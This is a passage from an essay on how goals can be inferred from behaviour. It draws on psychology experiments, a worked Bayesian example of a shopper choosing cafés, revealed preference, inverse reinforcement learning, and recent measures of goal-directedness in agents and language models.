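Wegner and colleagues interpret this as a new action emerging from an old one. In their view, the students set out to drink coffee, lost sight of why while they struggled with the cup, and ended up seeking or avoiding stimulation. If so, people can acquire a goal in the middle of an action without deliberating about it, as the man at the pump might if the poisoner spoke to him halfway through. But each group had only 8 to 13 students, and the questionnaire mentioned a taste for loud or soft music. The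 students with awkward cups may have been more ready to believe what it suggested about coffee, and then chosen the volume they expected to enjoy, without having stimulation as a goal.

Later studies give the theory mixed support. None of those described here repeated the cup experiment. In *What am I doing?*, Potts and Carlson (2021) had people memorise sequences of letters and move a cursor to each letter in turn. The researchers made the sequences harder to remember or the targets harder to hit. Both kinds of difficulty affected how people described what they were doing, though the effects differed in some ways from earlier findings.

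Calderon, Ask and colleagues (2019), in *The mental representation of true and false intentions*, found no effect in a different task. They had 151 people prepare to fetch 27 things from an office, or to pretend this was their errand. Some had a list of office supplies, and others had an odd list that included a rubber duck and running shoes. The researchers expected the odd errand to make people think in more detail and so sort the items into more groups. In every condition, people made between six and seven groups on average. However, they did not find the odd list reliably harder to sort, so the errand may not have been difficult in the way the theory requires.

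The questionnaire that Vallacher and Wegner designed to measure how people prefer to describe actions also has a problem, because people may choose a description partly for how positive it sounds. It asks, for example, whether taking a test is better described as "answering questions" or as "showing one's knowledge". *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) used the questionnaire with 11,775 people to test a different theory, about how people think of distant events. Its pretests showed that the higher and lower options also differed in how positive they sounded. This does not affect the cup experiment, which used its own descriptions.

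Even if difficulty does make people think of their action in lower-level terms, their goal may stay the same. A student with the awkward cup may be thinking only about getting it to her mouth without spilling. But if she sees that it is empty, she will put it down, because she was lifting it to drink.

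## Inferring a shopper's goal: how generality can be tested

Anscombe's "Why?" questions need someone to answer them, but an observer can also learn about a person's goal by watching what she does when her circumstances change, as when the coffee drinker finds her cup empty. An invented example shows how an observer can distinguish a general goal from a specific one this way.

A town has eight shops: two cafés, two bakeries, two bookshops and two florists. A man leaves home and visits café A. His goal might have been to be happy, to get what one kind of shop sells, such as coffee, or to visit one particular shop. If he only wanted to be happy, he was equally likely to visit any shop, so the chance that he would visit café A was 1/8. If he wanted coffee, the chance was 1/2, and if he wanted to visit café A, it was 1.

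Suppose that before he set out, we gave each of these three levels of generality a probability of 1/3. There is only one version of wanting to be happy, but wanting a good has four versions and wanting to visit a particular shop has eight, so these have to share their 1/3. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the probability each goal had beforehand by how likely it made the visit, then scale the results to add up to 1:

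| Goal | Probability before | Chance of visiting café A | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To be happy | 1/3 | 1/8 | 1/24 | 1/3 |
| To get coffee | 1/12 | 1/2 | 1/24 | 1/3 |
| To visit café A | 1/24 | 1 | 1/24 | 1/3 |

The visit rules out the other goals, such as getting bread, but leaves these three equally likely. "To visit café A" predicts the visit best, but it started with the lowest probability. If all thirteen goals had started with the same probability, it would now have a probability of 8/13, just because it most closely matches what he did.

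The next day café A is shut, and the man goes to café B. The chance of this was 1 if he wanted coffee and 1/7 if he wanted to be happy, because seven shops were open. The goal of visiting café A doesn't imply anything about where he goes when it is shut, so we treat the seven open shops as equally likely under that goal, which also gives 1/7. The probability that he wants coffee rises from 1/3 to 7/9, and the probabilities of the other two goals fall to 1/9 each.

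If café A had been open and he had gone back there, the probability that his goal was to visit café A would have risen to 8/13. If it had been shut and he had gone to a florist, we would have ruled out coffee as his goal. The second day is informative because the three goals would lead to different behaviour when café A is shut.

After the second visit, someone could suggest a goal that fits even better: to visit café A on the first day and café B on the second. But there were 56 possible pairs of visits, so there are 56 goals of this kind. If we had included them as a fourth level from the start, giving each level a probability of 1/4, coffee would now have a probability of 7/10, and the other three goals, including this one and the wish to be happy, would have 1/10 each.

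These numbers depend on the starting shares and on the list of goals. For example, the man might want coffee from café A if it is open and from café B if not. This goal also predicts both visits with certainty, and if we add it and the seven goals like it as a further level, it is exactly as likely as simply wanting coffee. We would have to watch him on more days when both cafés are open to find out whether he prefers one.

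### Aliens in a maze

People seem to infer goals in a similar way. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze. They told the participants that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places, marked A, B and C. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal.

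A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do, while an observer has to work back from what somebody does to her goal. The researchers modelled this with the same rule that we applied to the shopper:

*P*(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ *P*(actions | goal, surroundings) × *P*(goal | surroundings)

In the model, an agent tends to take the shortest route to its goal but sometimes strays from it. In some mazes, a wall blocked the direct way to B, so an alien going around the wall could have been heading for either A or B. In others, the wall had a gap. If the alien still went around the wall, people thought B was a less likely goal, because the alien could have taken a short cut to B through the gap.

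In a second experiment, another 16 people watched a longer stretch of each journey and judged which goal the alien had had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien make up to four journeys to the same place, and then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The researchers compared these judgements with the predictions of four models. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect fit:

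| What the model assumes | Judging during the journey | Judging afterwards | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is wherever the alien last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The third experiment tested how specific a goal people infer. Baker and colleagues point out that we can explain any route perfectly by adding enough stops to the inferred goal, so we risk finding a purpose in every accidental detour. A woman who walks home from work by an indirect route once may just have wandered, but if she passes the same grocer on her way home from work, from the doctor and from a meeting across town, she probably means to go there. Likewise, people in the experiment became more confident that an alien was making a deliberate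 stop when it passed through the same point from several starting places, especially if that took it far out of its way.

Even babies seem to expect goals to stay the same when circumstances change. Baker and colleagues describe studies by György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and others in which infants aged six to twelve months expected a moving shape to take an efficient route to the same goal after the obstacles had changed.

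The close fit in the maze experiments shows how people attribute goals, but not that they do so correctly, because the aliens had no goals. The researchers also told people that the aliens were intelligent, and in the first two experiments they marked the possible goals with letters. But a passer-by who sees a man enter a café has to think of the possible goals herself. In the first experiment, a simple rule based on the last movement did almost as well as the best model. The two differed mainly when the latest movement was ambiguous but the earlier route was not.

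The best model of the first two experiments allowed an alien's goal to change. When an alien ignored the gap, went around the wall and then turned towards B, the model inferred that its goal had changed, and people also quickly switched to judging that B was the goal. So an observer can sometimes tell that an agent has acquired a new goal on the way. But the movements do not show whether the agent deliberated about the change or just saw something it liked better.

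### Reading utilities off choices

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose. According to the theory of revealed preference, associated with Paul Samuelson, someone who takes one thing when she could have had another reveals that she prefers the first. Suppose the man in our example has a voucher. He chooses coffee over tea, tea over bread, and coffee over bread. We can represent these choices with a utility function that gives coffee 3, tea 2 and bread 1. The values 100, 2 and 1 would also work, because so far only their order matters.

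We can give the distances between the numbers a meaning by offering the shopper gambles. Suppose we set the utility of coffee at 1 and bread at 0, and he is equally happy with tea for certain or a gamble with a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of bread. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so tea has a utility of 0.7.

If utilities are nothing more than this, tea has a higher utility than bread because the man would choose it, not the other way round. His utility function summarises his choices, so it cannot be an input to them. It is also not a goal that he adopted by deliberating, because he may never have thought about his choices as a whole.

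The summary is still useful because it predicts that he will take coffee if we offer him all three, and he could prove it wrong by taking bread. But it does little to explain why he went to a café, since saying that coffee has the highest utility for him only reports that he tends to choose it.

Other theorists think utilities measure something that exists before the choice, such as how strongly a person desires each outcome. On that view, utilities can be inputs to deliberation. But then we need some reason to think the same desires lie behind different kinds of choice, and the students who preferred one bet but put a higher price on the other give us reason not to assume this.

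People also fail to get things they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept revealed preference as an approximation that often works, but warn that somebody who misses an achievable goal did not necessarily want to miss it. If the man walks past both cafés while looking at his phone, revealed preference, applied strictly, implies that he preferred to go without coffee.

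### Maurice stays at home

Transitivity gives decision theory some content, but John Broome's example of Maurice shows how easily the theory can lose it. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay. His preferences therefore go round in a circle:

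home > Rome > mountaineering > home

As with the self-torturer, no utility function fits these preferences. But Maurice can answer that staying at home after turning down Rome is not the same outcome as staying at home after turning down the mountains. If we treat them as two outcomes, his preferences form a straight line:

home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering

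This sounds reasonable, because only the second stay at home is cowardly, but anyone can do the same with any set of choices. If we describe every outcome partly by what the person turned down, Maurice's three choices involve six different outcomes, and none of them appears in more than one choice. He could then choose in any way at all without violating transitivity. Nor can we test how he ranks his two ways of staying at home, because he can never face a choice between them.

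Outcomes described in this much detail fit whatever the person did, just as the goal of visiting café A on the first day and café B on the second does.

Broome's remedy is to treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason to prefer one way of staying at home, Maurice's preferences are consistent. If he prefers staying at home after an invitation by post to staying at home after one by telephone, and can give no reason, we should treat the two as the same outcome, and his preferences may then turn out to be inconsistent.

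The rule creates a problem for anyone who thinks that rationality requires only consistency, a position that Broome (1993) calls moderate Humeanism and challenges in *Can a Humean be moderate?* To apply his rule, we have to judge which preferences it is rational to have, so we are criticising preferences for something other than inconsistency. Without the rule, it seems that any preferences can pass the test.

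*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, an essay on this argument, defends moderate Humeanism. It argues that standard decision theory assumes that the description of a choice already includes everything relevant to the agent, so the theory can't be used to judge whether the description is legitimate. That seems right about how people use the theory, since someone has to describe Maurice's options before anyone can calculate. But it also means that we can't tell from the theory alone whether Maurice is irrational. We have to find out what matters to him, and if we do that by looking for a description that makes him consistent, we will always find one.

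An observer who only wants to predict what Maurice will do can use a different test. If he chose not to stay at home because it would look cowardly, he should also refuse to stay at home when someone invites him to go white-water rafting, and he should be happy to stay if he has a broken leg, because then nobody could call him a coward. If the distinction works only for the choice that prompted it, it explains nothing. This test doesn't need a theory of which preferences are rational, so it can't replace Broome's rule, since a man who reliably stays at home when he is invited by telephone would pass it.

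### A reward that fits any behaviour

Computer scientists face the same difficulties when they try to work out goals from behaviour automatically. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes an agent's behaviour and tries to find the reward that the agent is collecting. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the rewards that would make a given pattern of behaviour the best possible one. These always include a constant reward, which is the same whatever the agent does.

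Suppose the shopper gets a reward of 1 every day, wherever he goes, and each day's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Whatever he does, his total is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

If the shopper gets a reward of 10 whatever he does, then visiting café A is a best possible choice, and so is walking into a lamp post. A constant reward is an extreme version of wanting to be happy, since it fits everything he could do and so can't be used to predict what he will do.

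Ng and Russell dealt with this by favouring, among the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour, one under which the agent would lose as much as possible by departing from that behaviour for a single step. This excludes a constant reward, but it can favour a reward that is too specific. If we have only seen the man go to café A, a reward for getting coffee scores badly, because he would lose nothing by going to café B. A reward for visiting café A scores better, although we have no evidence that he cares which café he goes to.

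Watching the agent in other environments helps here too. Armstrong and Mindermann report that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh found in 2016 that this kind of ambiguity disappears if we can see what a perfectly rational agent does in a wide enough range of environments. The remaining ambiguity is harmless, such as whether we measure rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100.

### Wanting coffee or failing to avoid it

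Real people are not perfectly rational, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this creates a worse problem. They describe a person by two things: a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns what she wants into behaviour, including any mistakes she makes on the way. We see only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). Many combinations of wants and planning produce the same behaviour, and the shopper's two visits fit all of these:

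| What he wants | How he plans |
|---|---|
| Coffee | He does what gets it |
| Nothing at all | He goes to café A, or to café B if A is shut, whatever he wants |
| To do exactly what he does | He takes the step with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid coffee | He always does what serves his goal worst |

The last of these sounds absurd, but the mathematics is simple. For any planner *p*, define an opposite planner −*p* that treats every reward as if it were its negative, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If we reverse both the planner and the reward, the two changes cancel out and the behaviour stays the same:

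(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

The paper's main result is that picking the simplest explanation does not help. The paper measures an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program for the last row of the table is about as long as one for the first, because it only has to add two minus signs.

The second and third rows are among the simplest explanations of the man's behaviour. The shortest program for any combination of wants and planning that fits his behaviour needs only a few extra lines to work out what he would do in every situation. Those lines can then either specify that he does this whatever he wants, or reward him for doing exactly this. Both explanations therefore have programs at most slightly longer than the shortest one.

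A realistic description probably has to be longer, because it must also specify which of his actions are mistakes and how serious they are. The paper illustrates this with experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of what someone wants would have to include how much the digits made her overpay for chocolate, and how much for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of their case as a conjecture, supported by evidence such as people's disagreement about which choices are rational. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the realistic description was very short.

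Shutting more shops would not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the man would do in every possible situation, and the four explanations still fit equally well. Our calculation reached 7/9 for coffee only because we assumed that he goes where he can get what he wants. Given that assumption, we can use new circumstances to tell general goals from specific ones, but not to justify the assumption.

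Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions did not come from observing behaviour alone. This seems right, and it makes the result less alarming than it first looks, because nobody would seriously suspect that the man hates coffee and keeps getting it by accident.

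The result matters more where people's assumptions differ. Suppose the man buys cigarettes every day and tells his friends that he wants to stop smoking. He may want to smoke and be telling his friends what they like to hear, or he may want to stop and be failing. If he swears whenever he lights one, we will probably favour the second explanation, but that assumes people swear when they fail at something they care about. Brain scans might help, though someone would have to decide which activity represents what he wants and which represents how he pursues it.

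### How much a goal predicts

We can ask how well a particular goal predicts what an agent does, instead of asking which goal it has. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The paper's measure compares two predictions. One assumes the agent pursues a certain goal with some degree of competence and otherwise acts as randomly as possible. The other assumes it acts completely at random. The score is how much better the first prediction fits the agent's behaviour than the second, on a logarithmic scale, using whichever degree of competence fits best.

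In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on wanting cheese gives an 80% chance that the mouse will go towards it. Using natural logarithms, this prediction's average score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. The random prediction gives each side an equal chance and scores log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always went towards the cheese, its goal-directedness would be 0.69, the maximum.

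We can apply the measure to two shoppers who each choose among the eight shops every day:

| Where he goes | To be happy | To get coffee | To visit café A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café A every day | 0 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| Café A half the time, café B the other half | 0 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

"To be happy" scores 0 for both men because it predicts no better than chance. For the man who uses both cafés, wanting coffee is the best explanation. For the man who always goes to café A, the narrower goal of wanting coffee from café A scores higher, but we would again have to shut café A to find out whether he is attached to it or just wants coffee.

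MacDermott and colleagues found something similar in a small simulation of an agent crossing a grid beside a cliff. They made the agent's goal easier by rewarding it for reaching any of several squares instead of just one. The agent still behaved as well as possible, but its score for that goal fell because many other ways of behaving would also have reached a rewarded square. When they searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest rewarded squares, so a narrower goal that included only those squares predicted its behaviour better.

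The measure does not rule out overly specific goals if we choose the wrong thing to measure. As MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, any deterministic agent gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. They note that there would be little point, for example, in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. They avoid the problem by measuring goals that concern the results of actions, not the actions themselves.

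The measure also gives the same score to an agent that always reaches a goal and one that always does the opposite. A mouse that ran away from the cheese every time would score 0.69 for wanting it. The researchers suggest that one could give such a mouse a negative score. That would distinguish the two cases by assuming that agents do not consistently act against their goals, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say we need.

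Suppose the man buys coffee only to stay awake, and his choice of shop affects how awake he is only through whether he drinks coffee. Another of their results is that his behaviour must then appear at least as goal-directed towards coffee as towards staying awake, so we could not tell from his visits alone that coffee is only a means for him. But if both cafés secretly switched to decaffeinated coffee and he found out, whether he kept going would help us tell.

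### Goal-directedness in language models

Researchers have since tried to measure goal-directedness in language models. A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) counts only the second kind of failure as a lack of goal-directedness. The researchers test a model on parts of a task to find out what it can do, then check whether it uses those abilities on the whole task. For example, a model that can take many measurements and average them would score badly if it took only one when the task called for an accurate estimate.

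This keeps a model's inability to achieve a goal from being mistaken for indifference to it. But the researchers choose the goal and give it to the model. Their measure shows how fully the model pursues that goal, and would not reveal that it was efficiently pursuing a different one.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) doubts that there is anything objective to measure. It criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and argues that researchers who look for goals inside a model face a similar problem, because they have to decide what in the model counts as a goal. It proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. The shoppers' scores partly support the paper's doubt, since they depend on whether we ask about coffee or café A. But once we have chosen to ask about coffee, the answer depends on whether the man goes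 to café B when café A is shut.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines both approaches. The researchers change an agent's surroundings, or give it tasks with several goals, and see whether its behaviour still fits the goal. They also use probes, which are simple programs trained to detect particular information in a model's internal activity. A probe might find that a model represents where its goal is, but that alone wouldn't show that the model is trying to get there, just as the man in our example presumably knows where the florists are without necessarily trying to reach one.
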